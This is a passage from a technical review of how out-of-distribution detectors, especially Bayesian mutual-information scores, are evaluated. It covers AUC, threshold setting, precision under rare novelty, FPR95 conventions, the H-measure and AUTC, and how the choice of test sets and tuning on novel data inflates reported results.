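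### An experiment that could settle it

The central experiment would train the same number of networks, perhaps 20, at each of several widths and training-set sizes, each from its own random start and with no shared pretraining. It would keep the familiar and novel images fixed, repeat the procedure several times, and report the AUC of MI and of entropy alongside the mean MI of each group. If MI's AUC held steady as MI fell, the collapse would be mostly a change of scale. If MI's AUC fell with width even when training data were plentiful, large networks would have lost the signal used for detection.

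For small networks, long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could provide a nearly exact posterior for comparison. If its MI stayed high on novel images while the ensemble's fell, the likely cause would be that training the ensemble samples the posterior poorly. If both fell, the cause would be the prior that the architecture implies, and better sampling wouldn't help.

Testing the averaging hypothesis requires changing how much a network averages while keeping its width fixed. One could replace average pooling with an operation that passes on only the strongest feature, then adjust training until the accuracy matched the original network's. If averaging was hiding the disagreement, the MI should rise and the average entropy of the individual networks should fall.

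## What the area leaves out when a threshold must be set

A detector in use must either flag each input or let it pass, so its user must choose a threshold. Detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently once their thresholds are set.

### Two detectors with the same area

Suppose detector A's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar inputs and one for novel inputs, with means 1.81 standard deviations apart. Detector B gives 80% of novel inputs a higher score than any familiar input, and its scores for the other 20% follow the same distribution as its scores for familiar inputs. Mutual information could behave like B if the plausible models disagreed about most novel inputs but agreed on the rest, for example by all classifying a dog as a cat.

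A's AUC, the chance that a random novel input outscores a random familiar one, is $\Phi(1.81/\sqrt2) = 0.90$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. B orders 80% of the pairs correctly and the rest at random, so its AUC is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% | 30% | 80% |
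| False positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% | 43% | 75% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 21%. Below that rate B catches more novel inputs, and above it A does. The AUC is the average height of the curve, with equal weight on every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the two differences cancel. Half of the weight goes to rates above 50%, where the detector would flag most familiar inputs and few users would accept the threshold. Only a hundredth goes to rates below 1%.

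### When novel inputs are rare

If one input in 1,000 is novel, a million inputs include 1,000 novel ones and 999,000 familiar ones, and a false positive rate of 1% produces 9,990 false alarms. A detects 303 of the novel inputs and B detects 802, so only about 3% of A's alarms and 7% of B's are real. Even if a detector caught every novel input at this false positive rate, about ten in eleven of its alarms would be false.

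The share of alarms that are real is the precision. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The AUC does not depend on $\pi$, so it cannot reflect this problem. For half of the alarms to be real, the true positive rate must be 999 times the false positive rate. B meets this condition with a false positive rate of 0.08%, where it catches 80% of the novel inputs. A meets it only at a threshold so high that it catches just 0.4% of them.

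### What each error costs

The right threshold also depends on how bad each error is. If a miss costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$, the average cost per input is

$$\pi\, c_M\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\, c_F\, \text{FPR}.$$

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the extra hits prevent more loss than the extra false alarms cause. On a smooth, concave ROC curve, the best threshold is therefore at the point where the slope equals $(1-\pi)c_F/(\pi c_M)$.

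The next table gives the lowest total penalty each detector can reach on a million inputs, again with one in 1,000 novel. Each false alarm adds one unit.

| Cost of a miss | Best use of A | Cost of A | Best use of B | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | flag 1.5% of familiar, catch 36% of novel | 79,000 | flag no familiar, catch 80% of novel | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | flag 64% of familiar, catch 98.5% of novel | 790,000 | flag everything | 999,000 |

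B has a much lower loss than A when each miss adds 100 units. When each miss adds 10,000 units, A has the lower loss, because B can find its last 20% of novel inputs only by flagging familiar inputs at the same rate. The first row may be realistic if a miss means that somebody relabels a photograph later, and the second if it means a missed disease.

### Setting a threshold from familiar inputs

To weigh false alarms against missed novel inputs, the user must know both error rates. Users often have plenty of familiar inputs but no representative sample of novel ones, so they set the threshold from the familiar inputs alone. They hold some back from training, compute the MI of each, and place the threshold near the top of those scores. Using training inputs instead would make the threshold too low, because the plausible models tend to agree more about them.

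If the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 999 held-out familiar inputs, a new familiar input has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. The new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten. In general, setting the threshold at the $k$-th highest of $n$ held-out scores gives a false positive rate of $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower this rate if the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

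This guarantee holds only if the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the model. It holds on average over possible held-out samples. For a particular sample of 999, the true false positive rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 held-out inputs and a threshold at the highest score, the average is still 1%, but the usual range is 0.03% to 3.7%. Reliably setting a threshold for the 0.08% rate that B needed above would take many thousands of familiar inputs.

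The detection rate cannot be estimated from the held-out scores. If A and B gave the same scores to familiar inputs, this procedure would give both the same threshold, yet one would catch 30% of novel inputs and the other 80%. Estimating the detection rate requires novel inputs, and the estimate applies only to novel inputs of that kind.

Another common rule picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For A, this threshold catches 82% of novel inputs and flags 18% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is novel, only 0.4% of the alarms are real, because the rule implicitly counts one miss as equal to 999 false alarms.

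Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, used Youden's J in a system that predicts weld quality from electrical measurements. They had no novel welds for setting the threshold, so they chose the one that best separated the model's errors from its correct predictions on familiar welds. The resulting threshold flags likely mistakes, but it doesn't fix either the false alarm rate or the detection rate for novelty.

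### When familiar inputs change

The guarantee on false alarms no longer holds when the familiar inputs change. If a new camera raises A's scores on familiar inputs by half a standard deviation, a threshold that flagged 1% of those inputs now flags 3.4%. If the scores rise by a whole standard deviation, it flags 9.2%.

Scores can drift even when nothing unusual happens. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting disturbances while a trained agent acts in a simulated environment, such as a lunar landing. One of its checks labelled the later steps of undisturbed landings as if a disturbance had begun. A detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge had a mean AUC of 0.812 on these false labels. Its scores tended to be higher late in a landing, so a threshold taken from early steps would produce many false alarms later.

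Retraining can move the scores too. When Kirsch's networks got wider, their MI fell on both digits and clothing while the AUC rose slightly, so a threshold set on the narrow networks would probably have missed more of the clothing if applied to the wider ones. Hahn and colleagues' welding system retrains whenever its detector reports a change, which happened at 17 of 53 stages in a simulated production run. Each retraining makes some novel welds familiar and alters the scores, so the old threshold needs checking again.

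The overall alarm rate is only a weak indicator of how many inputs are novel. With A's threshold at the 1% setting, a tenfold rise in novel inputs, from one in 1,000 to one in 100, raises the alarm rate only from 1.03% to 1.29%. A small change in the scores of familiar inputs could cause the same rise. Someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged inputs to tell which has happened.

### Measuring part of the curve

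The partial AUC measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing that area by the chosen rate gives the average true positive rate over the range. For false positive rates up to 1%, the average is 0.21 for A and 0.80 for B, the difference that matters to a user who can tolerate few false alarms. This range adds only 0.002 to A's full AUC and 0.008 to B's.

Someone has to choose the range of false-positive rates for the partial AUC, and the result depends on few familiar inputs. In a test with 10,000 familiar images, the partial AUC for rates up to 1% depends on how the 100 highest-scoring familiar images rank against the novel ones. The partial AUC also ignores how rare novel inputs are, although choosing the range with their rarity in mind can partly make up for this.

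Many researchers instead report the false positive rate at 95% detection, usually written FPR95, but they define it differently. In *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of novel ones. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, though it mentions the other convention. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats novel inputs as the positive class but applies the 95% to familiar ones.

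The choice reverses the order of the two detectors:

| Meaning of FPR95 | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs flagged when catching 95% of novel ones | 43% | 75% |
| Novel inputs missed when accepting 95% of familiar ones | 43% | 19% |

A has the same value in both rows because its two bell curves are mirror images. For B, catching 95% of novel inputs requires flagging some that look familiar, whereas accepting 95% of familiar inputs doesn't. A reader who compares FPR95 across papers without checking the definition could therefore choose the wrong detector. A user can set the threshold for the second row's version from familiar data. Even so, if one input in 1,000 were novel, fewer than 2% of either detector's alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 5%.

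Detectors with similar AUCs can have very different FPR95s. In *AnomalyClaw*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for defects and other anomalies by repeatedly checking an image against normal examples. They compared it with asking the same vision-language model for a single judgement. On photographs of retail goods, the AUC was 0.878 for their system and 0.872 for the single judgement, but at 95% detection their system flagged 53.3% of normal images, while the single judgement flagged 90.0%. On brain scans, their system had a higher AUC than the single judgement (0.685 against 0.616) but flagged slightly more of the normal scans (75.0% against 71.7%).

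These tests used 120 images per domain, and the reported rates are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests 60 normal images in each. If so, the increase on brain scans amounts to two images. With 60 anomalous images, catching 95% means missing at most three, so a few unusually low scores can determine the threshold. The difference on retail goods is much larger, at 22 images, but it also depends on a few such scores.

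### Precision and recall

Another remedy replaces the ROC curve with a plot of precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. The area under this curve is usually calculated as the average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j,$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after lowering the threshold past the $j$-th distinct score. Each increase in recall counts in proportion to the share of alarms that are real at that point.

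The area depends on the mix of inputs, as it should if the mix matches the one in use:

| Share of novel inputs | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

With equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, the two detectors look similar, but when novel inputs are rare, detector A is nearly useless at most thresholds. But test sets seldom have a realistic mix, because researchers usually use however many inputs the public datasets contain.

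The precision-recall area can mislead when most test items are novel. Toure and Stephens's film-review experiment used 872 familiar reviews and 7,600 novel news articles, so 89.7% of the test items were novel. A single deterministic network, whose MI is zero for every item, had an AUC of 0.500 but a precision-recall area of 0.897. Its MI could not distinguish novel items from familiar ones, so the area equalled the share of novel items. With the familiar reviews as the positive class, the same scores had an area of 0.103.

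An ensemble of five networks had an area of 0.930 in that experiment. This high figure is only 0.033 above what a useless detector would score, and the ensemble's AUC was a modest 0.658. The choice of positive class also changed which method looked better. The ensemble scored higher than a Bayesian network with compressed weight matrices when novel items were the positives (0.930 to 0.919), but lower when familiar items were the positives (0.267 to 0.302).

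Reporting the share of novel inputs next to the area avoids the worst misunderstandings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports a separate average precision for each share. A user can also calculate the precision for any expected $\pi$ by putting the true and false positive rates from the ROC curve into the formula above. This still requires many familiar inputs to estimate very low false positive rates accurately.

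### Averaging over costs

In 2009 the statistician David Hand made a more basic objection to the AUC. Suppose users differ in how bad they consider a miss compared with a false alarm, each chooses the threshold that minimizes their own loss, and we average those losses. Hand showed that ranking classifiers by AUC amounts to ranking them by such an average, with weights that depend on each classifier's own scores. But the weights should be the same for two detectors on the same problem, because the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm depends on the problem rather than the detector.

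Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes that range in advance. Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss cost $1-c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The loss at the best threshold is

$$L(c) = \min_t \big[\,c\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t) + (1-c)\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(t))\,\big].$$

The H-measure averages this loss with a fixed weighting $w(c)$ and compares it with the loss $L_0(c)$ of a user who can only flag everything or nothing:

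$$H = 1 - \frac{\int L(c)\,w(c)\,dc}{\int L_0(c)\,w(c)\,dc}.$$

H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Hand suggested the weighting $w(c) = 6c(1-c)$, which gives most weight to cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious. With this weighting and equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, H is 0.52 for A and 0.70 for B, although their AUCs are equal.

The H-measure makes the assumption about costs explicit, but someone still has to choose it. Roughly equal costs are a strange default when novel inputs are rare and dangerous. A weighting concentrated on high miss costs would favour A, as the cost table showed. The value also depends on $\pi$, so an unrealistic test mix distorts it unless the researcher sets $\pi$ separately.

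### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) in 2023 because they wanted a measure that penalises poor separation between the scores of the two groups. It first rescales all the scores so that the lowest in the test is 0 and the highest is 1. It then averages the two error rates over every threshold between them:

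$$\text{AUTC} = \frac12 \int_0^1 \big[\,\text{FPR}(t) + 1 - \text{TPR}(t)\,\big]\,dt.$$

Lower values are better. The formula has a simpler form, because a familiar input with score $s$ is a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to $s$. The area under the false positive rate is therefore the mean familiar score, and the area under the miss rate is 1 minus the mean novel score. So

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac12\big[\,1 - (\text{mean novel score} - \text{mean familiar score})\,\big],$$

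with both means taken after rescaling.

The *AUTC* documentation page for the software library pytorch-ood has an example that shows the measure's appeal. It draws familiar scores evenly from 0 to 1 and shifts the novel scores upwards by either 2 or 10. The AUC is 1 in both cases because the groups do not overlap. By the formula above, the AUTC is about 0.17 for the smaller shift and 0.05 for the larger. With the larger gap, a threshold can be placed less accurately and still separate the groups.

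But the rescaling makes the AUTC sensitive to changes that don't affect the ranking. The eight MI scores from the earlier ROC example have an AUTC of 0.31. If the highest novel score rises from 0.60 to 2.40 bits, the AUC stays at 0.8125 and no existing threshold produces more errors. The AUTC still worsens to 0.36, because the rescaling squeezes the other seven scores together. In a test with thousands of inputs, one score ten times the next highest would shrink the difference between the means about tenfold and push the AUTC towards 0.5.

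This is a serious drawback for MI, which often clusters near zero with a long tail of higher values. The AUTC also gives equal weight to every threshold on the rescaled range, though a user has no more reason to try every threshold than to try every false positive rate. It also doesn't determine which threshold to use.

The AUTC has seen some adoption, including in pytorch-ood. Hahn and colleagues discuss it in their review of measures but report their own score, based on the gap between the quality model's performance on familiar and novel welds. Papers still usually report the AUC and FPR95, as *OpenMIBOOD* does.

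### Why researchers still report the AUC

A researcher who proposes a new score usually doesn't know who will use it, how rare unfamiliar inputs will be or how much harm each error will do. Any single threshold would suit only some of those users. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) gives the usual defence of the AUC, that the choice of a decision boundary doesn't bias it. *OOD-RL-Bench* adds that the AUC doesn't depend on the class mix, and recommends it as the main threshold-free measure, with precision-recall area as a secondary one.

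In theory, an ideal score can be chosen separately from the threshold. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ratio of novel to familiar density has the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate, so it has both the highest AUC and the lowest FPR95. The same score is best whether a user wants to limit one kind of error or minimise total loss, and only the threshold changes. More generally, if one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the first detector has a higher AUC and is at least as good for every user.

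The AUC is also less noisy on small tests, because every input contributes to it. With 60 familiar and 60 novel inputs, the standard error would be about 0.03 for A's AUC and about 0.12 for its false positive rate at 95% detection. A researcher comparing many versions of a score on limited data may reasonably use the AUC first.

This defence applies to comparisons between rankings, and it weakens when ROC curves cross, because the detector with the higher AUC may then be worse for most users. Not knowing exactly how much each kind of error matters to them doesn't justify weighting every false positive rate equally. Someone who expects one novel input in 1,000 already knows that only the far left of the curve can be useful. For detecting a classifier's mistakes, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend a different area,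 the average error rate on the inputs the classifier accepts. They also accept that some uses may call for a narrower range, or even a single operating point.

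## How the choice of test inputs decides the result

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to choose which familiar and which novel inputs to test. The AUC describes a score together with those two sets, so one trained model can have many AUCs. Suppose the familiar inputs come from several groups with shares $f_i$, and the novel inputs from several groups with shares $n_j$. If $A_{ij}$ is the AUC for novel group $j$ against familiar group $i$, the overall AUC is

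$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, n_j\, A_{ij},$$

because a random pair combines familiar group $i$ with novel group $j$ with probability $f_i n_j$. By changing the shares, a researcher can move the result anywhere between the lowest $A_{ij}$ and the highest without changing the model.

### Near and far novelty

Researchers often divide novel inputs by how closely they resemble the known classes in meaning. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes near novelty, which is similar to the known classes, from far novelty, which is less similar and easier to detect. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox would be near novelty and a truck would be far novelty.

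The benchmark in *probly* tests both kinds with ImageNet as the familiar data. One of its near sets, SSB-hard, contains 49,000 images from the classes that are easiest to confuse with ImageNet's 1,000. The other, NINCO, contains 5,879 images that its makers checked one by one to make sure none showed an ImageNet class. The far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of species from a citizen-science website) and Textures (close-ups of patterned surfaces). The table gives the AUC of MI, averaged over three runs.

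| Source of the models | SSB-hard | NINCO | Near mean | iNaturalist | Textures | Far mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.783 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.842 | 0.821 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| Variational inference | 0.692 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.778 |
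| Ensemble of last layers | 0.559 | 0.803 | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.815 | 0.733 |

The far mean is higher than the near mean in every row, as expected, but for the ensemble the difference is only 0.037, while the two near sets differ by 0.132. NINCO was easier than both far sets for every method in the table except the ensemble of last layers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the ensemble's AUC was 0.901 on CIFAR-100, the near set, and 0.897 on Places365, a far set. "Near" and "far" describe what an image means to a person, which doesn't reliably predict how much the sampled models will disagree about it.

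The mean AUC on the near datasets also depends on how they are weighted. Here SSB-hard and NINCO have equal weight, but pooling their images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight and lower the ensemble's mean from 0.78 to 0.73.

An AUC can also be lowered by test images that are labelled novel but show familiar classes. NINCO's images were inspected because earlier test sets contained some that showed ImageNet classes. If a share $c$ of the supposedly novel images are familiar and score like other familiar images, an AUC of $A$ becomes $(1-c)A + c/2$. With $c = 0.2$, an AUC of 0.85 would fall to 0.78. The benchmark doesn't establish how much of SSB-hard's difficulty comes from such images and how much from its deliberately confusing classes.

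The choice of novel set changes which method looks best. The ensemble beat the Laplace approximation on SSB-hard and iNaturalist but lost to it on NINCO and Textures. The ensemble of last layers was only slightly better than chance on SSB-hard, but it nearly matched the ensemble of whole networks on Textures. A single ordinary network, which has no MI, had AUCs of 0.777 on the near sets and 0.779 on the far sets with another uncertainty score. The ensemble's MI beat it by only 0.006 on the near sets but by 0.041 on the far sets.

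### Leaving out one class at a time

Image collections differ in many ways besides the objects they show. A researcher can avoid these differences by training on all but one class of a single dataset and using the missing class as the novel one. *PRISM-AMC* (Akram, Graham and Vikalo, 2026) did this with radio signals. Its network identifies a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry information. The data are real transmissions with 11 kinds of modulation, recorded one metre and six metres from the transmitter.

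Akram and colleagues left each class out of training in turn and estimated the MI from 50 dropout runs per signal. The mean AUC was 0.696, but the AUCs ranged from 0.484 to 0.971. Four were above 0.9, and five were between 0.484 and 0.540, close to guessing. The table shows some of the classes and the mean MI of WBFM and GFSK, two classes that were familiar in most of the tests.

| Class left out | Its mean MI | Mean MI of WBFM | Mean MI of GFSK | AUC |
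|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.380 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.971 |
| PAM4 | 0.481 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.967 |
| QAM64 | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.916 |
| QPSK | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.631 |
| GFSK | 0.044 | 0.032 | (left out) | 0.508 |
| WBFM | 0.038 | (left out) | 0.030 | 0.491 |
| QAM16 | 0.030 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.484 |

When QAM16 was the novel class, its mean mutual information was a third as high as that of WBFM and GFSK, two classes the network had trained on. Both are hard to recognise. A network trained on all 11 classes still labelled only 63% of WBFM signals and 57% of GFSK signals correctly.

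The rows for WBFM and GFSK suggest that the network confuses the two classes. GFSK's mean MI was about 0.09 when both classes were familiar and 0.030 when WBFM was missing from training. WBFM's mean MI fell in the same way when GFSK was missing. When both classes were familiar, the dropout samples probably gave different predictions about which of the two a signal was. Removing one class from training would have removed this source of variation, and the network probably gave the missing class's signals the label of the other. These novel signals then had low MI for the same reason as dogs shown to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.

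Ambiguity between two well-represented classes should mostly raise the average entropy, but here the MI was also high. This fits the strong correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found between the two quantities on images.

Detection would look nearly perfect in a study that left out only BPSK or PAM4, and would appear to fail in one that left out only QAM16. Akram and colleagues don't report how much their results vary when the model is retrained, so small differences between classes may not be reliable, but the range across classes is far too wide to be explained by the noise seen in other studies. They suggest combining MI with the distance between a signal's features and those of the known classes.

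### New classes and changed appearances

An input can be unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs because it belongs to a new class, such as a truck, or because it shows a known class with a changed appearance, such as a cat filmed at night. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues list both among the unknown situations a model may face, then restrict their work to new classes. Many benchmarks, including the four ImageNet tests above, also test only new classes, so their AUCs provide little evidence about how well a method detects changes in the appearance of known ones.

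Flagging an input from a new class is useful because any confident label for it is wrong. When only the appearance has changed, whether a flag is useful depends on whether the model still works and on what the user wants to know. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every familiar image and 80% of the images from a new camera. An ideal score for detecting mistakes would be higher for the mislabelled 20% than for any familiar image, and the remaining 80% would score like familiar images. If a researcher counts all the new camera's images as novel, this score has an AUC of only $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. A score that only recognised the camera could have an AUC of 1, but it wouldn't help the user decide which of the new images' labels to trust.

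A change in conditions can greatly reduce a network's accuracy even when the classes stay the same. In another experiment, Akram and colleagues simulated four kinds of modulation and varied the mismatch in frequency between transmitter and receiver. They trained an ordinary network on seven levels of mismatch, one after another. After this training, it labelled 99.9% of signals correctly at the last level but only 59.5% at the first. The network had been trained on the earlier conditions and had forgotten them, but a user would want a warning just as if the conditions were new. Akram and colleagues did not test whether MI would have provided one.

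To cover both needs, a researcher can report three AUCs, each comparing the familiar inputs with a different group: inputs from new classes, inputs from known classes in a new form that the model still labels correctly, and inputs from known classes in a new form that it mislabels. A user worried about mistakes would want the AUC for the correctly labelled group to be near 0.5 and the other two to be high. A user checking whether a camera has been replaced would want all three to be high.

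### Which familiar inputs

If the familiar inputs are training items, the AUC may partly measure the model's memory of those items. Suppose MI has the same distribution for held-out photographs from the familiar source as for photographs of new kinds of objects. In both groups, 80% of the photographs have the same distribution of MI as the training items, and the other 20% have higher MI than any training item. When the familiar inputs are held-out photographs, the AUC is correctly 0.5. When they are training photographs, it is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which looks like weak detection of novelty but reflects only whether the model trained on an item.

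The same mistake is well known in tests of accuracy. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues note that scoring a model on its own training data typically gives results that are too optimistic. The benchmark in *probly* avoids this mistake by using separate test images as the familiar group. A paper that reports separating "seen" from "unseen" inputs should therefore say whether its familiar inputs were training items.

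Among held-out inputs, the share of ambiguous ones can decide which score wins. Suppose that against clear familiar images, predictive entropy has an AUC of 0.90 and MI has 0.86, while against ambiguous familiar images entropy has 0.30 and MI has 0.70. If a share $a$ of the familiar images are ambiguous, the overall AUCs are

$$\text{entropy: } 0.90 - 0.60\,a, \qquad \text{MI: } 0.86 - 0.16\,a.$$

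Entropy and MI have the same AUROC at $a = 0.09$. With the same models and novel images, MI has a higher AUROC than entropy on a test set with more ambiguity and a lower one on a cleaner test set. Li and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the familiar group contains only multi-label photographs.

This may be why MI did better than entropy on Smith and Gal's deliberately ambiguous digits, while entropy did better on the ordinary image collections of Schweighofer and colleagues. But MI doesn't always have an advantage on ambiguous familiar inputs, because it was also high on the two radio classes that the network distinguished poorly.

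### Detectors that recognise a dataset

A detector can also get a high AUC by learning what one novel dataset looks like. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) studied detectors that use a trained classifier's internal features and have some settings chosen using novel images. Researchers usually test such detectors on other images from the same novel dataset. This test can reveal that a detector has memorised individual images, but not that it has learned to recognise the dataset.

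To measure the difference, Lee and Kang split the familiar validation images and each novel dataset in half. For each novel dataset they then compared two procedures:

1. Fit the detector on one half of the familiar images and one half of that novel dataset, then test it on the remaining halves.
2. Fit it on the same familiar images and on halves of all the other novel datasets, then test it on the same images as before.

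Both procedures use novel images for fitting and differ only in the source of those images. Lee and Kang use the term "inflation" for the drop in AUC from the first procedure to the second. They compared the procedures on 11 pretrained ImageNet networks with five novel datasets, and on six designs trained on CIFAR-100 with six novel datasets.

They also used a reference score that uses no novel images. This score is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, divided by the variance of the distances to all the class averages. The table compares this score, averaged over networks and datasets, with detectors that fit progressively more.

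| What the detector fits on novel images | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weights on 13 summary quantities | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights on all the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, weighting all the features appeared to raise the AUC by 0.098 over the reference, but only about a quarter of that gain remained on a new source. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain was 0.137, but on a new source the detector did worse than the score that used no novel images.

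The effect is larger when the threshold is fixed to accept 95% of familiar images. The detector that weighted all the ImageNet features then missed 4.98% of novel images under the first procedure and 35.32% under the second. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 26.20% and 79.84%, while the reference score missed 72.72% under both. If novel images came from a new source, a user who relied on the reported ImageNet figure would miss about seven times as many as expected.

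The number of fitted weights explains little of the inflation. When Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters reading the same 13 quantities, the inflation rose from 0.019 to 0.036, and the AUC on new sources barely changed. The inflation depended much more on whether the detector could tell which known class an image resembled. They gave one detector an image's distances to every class average in a fixed order, and gave another the same distances sorted by size. The first could learn, for example, that pictures from Textures tend to lie close to a particular class, while the second could use the pattern of distances without knowing which class each belonged to. On ImageNet, inflation was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 with the fixed order and 0.068 with sorting. The fixed order gave more inflation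 on all 17 networks.

A formula describes the loss for detectors that add up weighted features. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average familiar image to the average image of novel dataset $t$, with features scaled so that familiar and novel images both have unit variance in every direction. A detector fitted on dataset $t$ points along $\Delta_t$, and one fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between these directions, and $d'$ is the separation between the two groups' mean scores in standard deviations, then

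$$d'_{\text{same source}} - d'_{\text{new source}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

If the two groups' scores follow bell curves, a separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92. For detectors that couldn't tell which class an image resembled, the average cosine was 0.91, which would lower the AUC on a new source to 0.90. For detectors that could tell, the average cosine was 0.42, which would lower it to 0.72. Across 274 combinations of network and detector input, the formula ranked the measured losses in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.973.

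"Dataset identity" is a slightly misleading name for what the second procedure removes. A detector fitted on photographs of species may do badly on textures because the two collections differ in lighting or compression, or because a texture is a different kind of novelty from an unknown plant. The comparison can't separate these causes, but the loss is the same for a user who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect. More variety in the fitting data helps. The inflation of the fixed-order detector on ImageNet fell from 0.137 with one other dataset to 0.083 with four, and was still falling.

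These results concern detectors fitted on novel data, and Lee and Kang didn't test MI. An MI score would have zero inflation if all its models and settings were fixed without looking at novel inputs, because the two procedures would then produce the same detector. This is an advantage of the Bayesian approach over many of its rivals, but the score can still work better on some sources than on others. The ensemble's AUC was 0.717 on one near set and 0.849 on another.

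The advantage disappears if a researcher uses the novel test set to choose the dropout rate, the network design or how to turn predictions into a score. A single such choice may do little harm. Choosing one constant on the target dataset inflated the AUC by 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100, and choosing it on the one dataset the benchmark reserves for tuning caused essentially no inflation on average. But that constant was part of a distance score, and nobody has shown that the inflation stays this small in a search over many Bayesian networks.

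### A high AUC when nothing has changed

In image tests, a score may respond to an incidental difference between the familiar and unfamiliar images, such as contrast or compression. In tests on sequences, the difference can be time. For example, the trajectory-divergence detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* reached its AUC of 0.812 by distinguishing late steps of undisturbed lunar landings from early ones.

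The benchmark doesn't test MI, but one of the other detectors is closely related to it. This detector is an ensemble of models that predict the lander's next state, and its score is the variance of their predictions. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, MI would rank inputs almost identically. The ensemble had an AUC of about 0.67 on the undisturbed landings. If it also had an AUC of 0.67 on landings with a real disturbance, using the same before-and-after comparison, that would be no evidence that it had detected the disturbance.

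Drift can also hide a signal. A detector based on the density of familiar states had an AUC of 0.376 on the undisturbed landings, which means its scores tended to fall over time. Comparing early steps with late ones would therefore make the detector look worse than it is.

*OOD-RL-Bench* corrects for timing by comparing each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed landing that started from the same random seed. Averaged over nine kinds of disturbance, the trajectory-divergence detector's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 under this comparison, so most of its apparent success came from when the steps occurred in the landing. A detector based on errors in predicting the next state fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The ensemble's AUC under the matched comparison was 0.720, which is evidence that its disagreement responds to disturbances.

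### Tests that would make an MI result persuasive

A persuasive test would separate a change of class from a change of source. For the classifier of cats and dogs, this takes four groups of held-out images:

| | Original photo collection | Security camera |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | cats and dogs | cats and dogs |
| New class | trucks | trucks |

Comparing trucks with cats and dogs from the same source shows whether MI detects the new class, while comparing cats and dogs from the two sources shows whether it responds to the camera. Most published tests change both the class and the source, which mixes the two effects. When a second source isn't available, leaving out each class in turn, as Akram and colleagues did, at least keeps the source constant. The paper should then report the AUC for every class, because few of the 11 classes in their study had an AUC close to the mean of 0.696.

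The researcher should choose the network design, the number of sampled models and the direction of the score before looking at the novel inputs. If a setting has to be tuned on novel data, the tuning and the test should use different sources, and the paper should report the result on each test source separately, including the worst.

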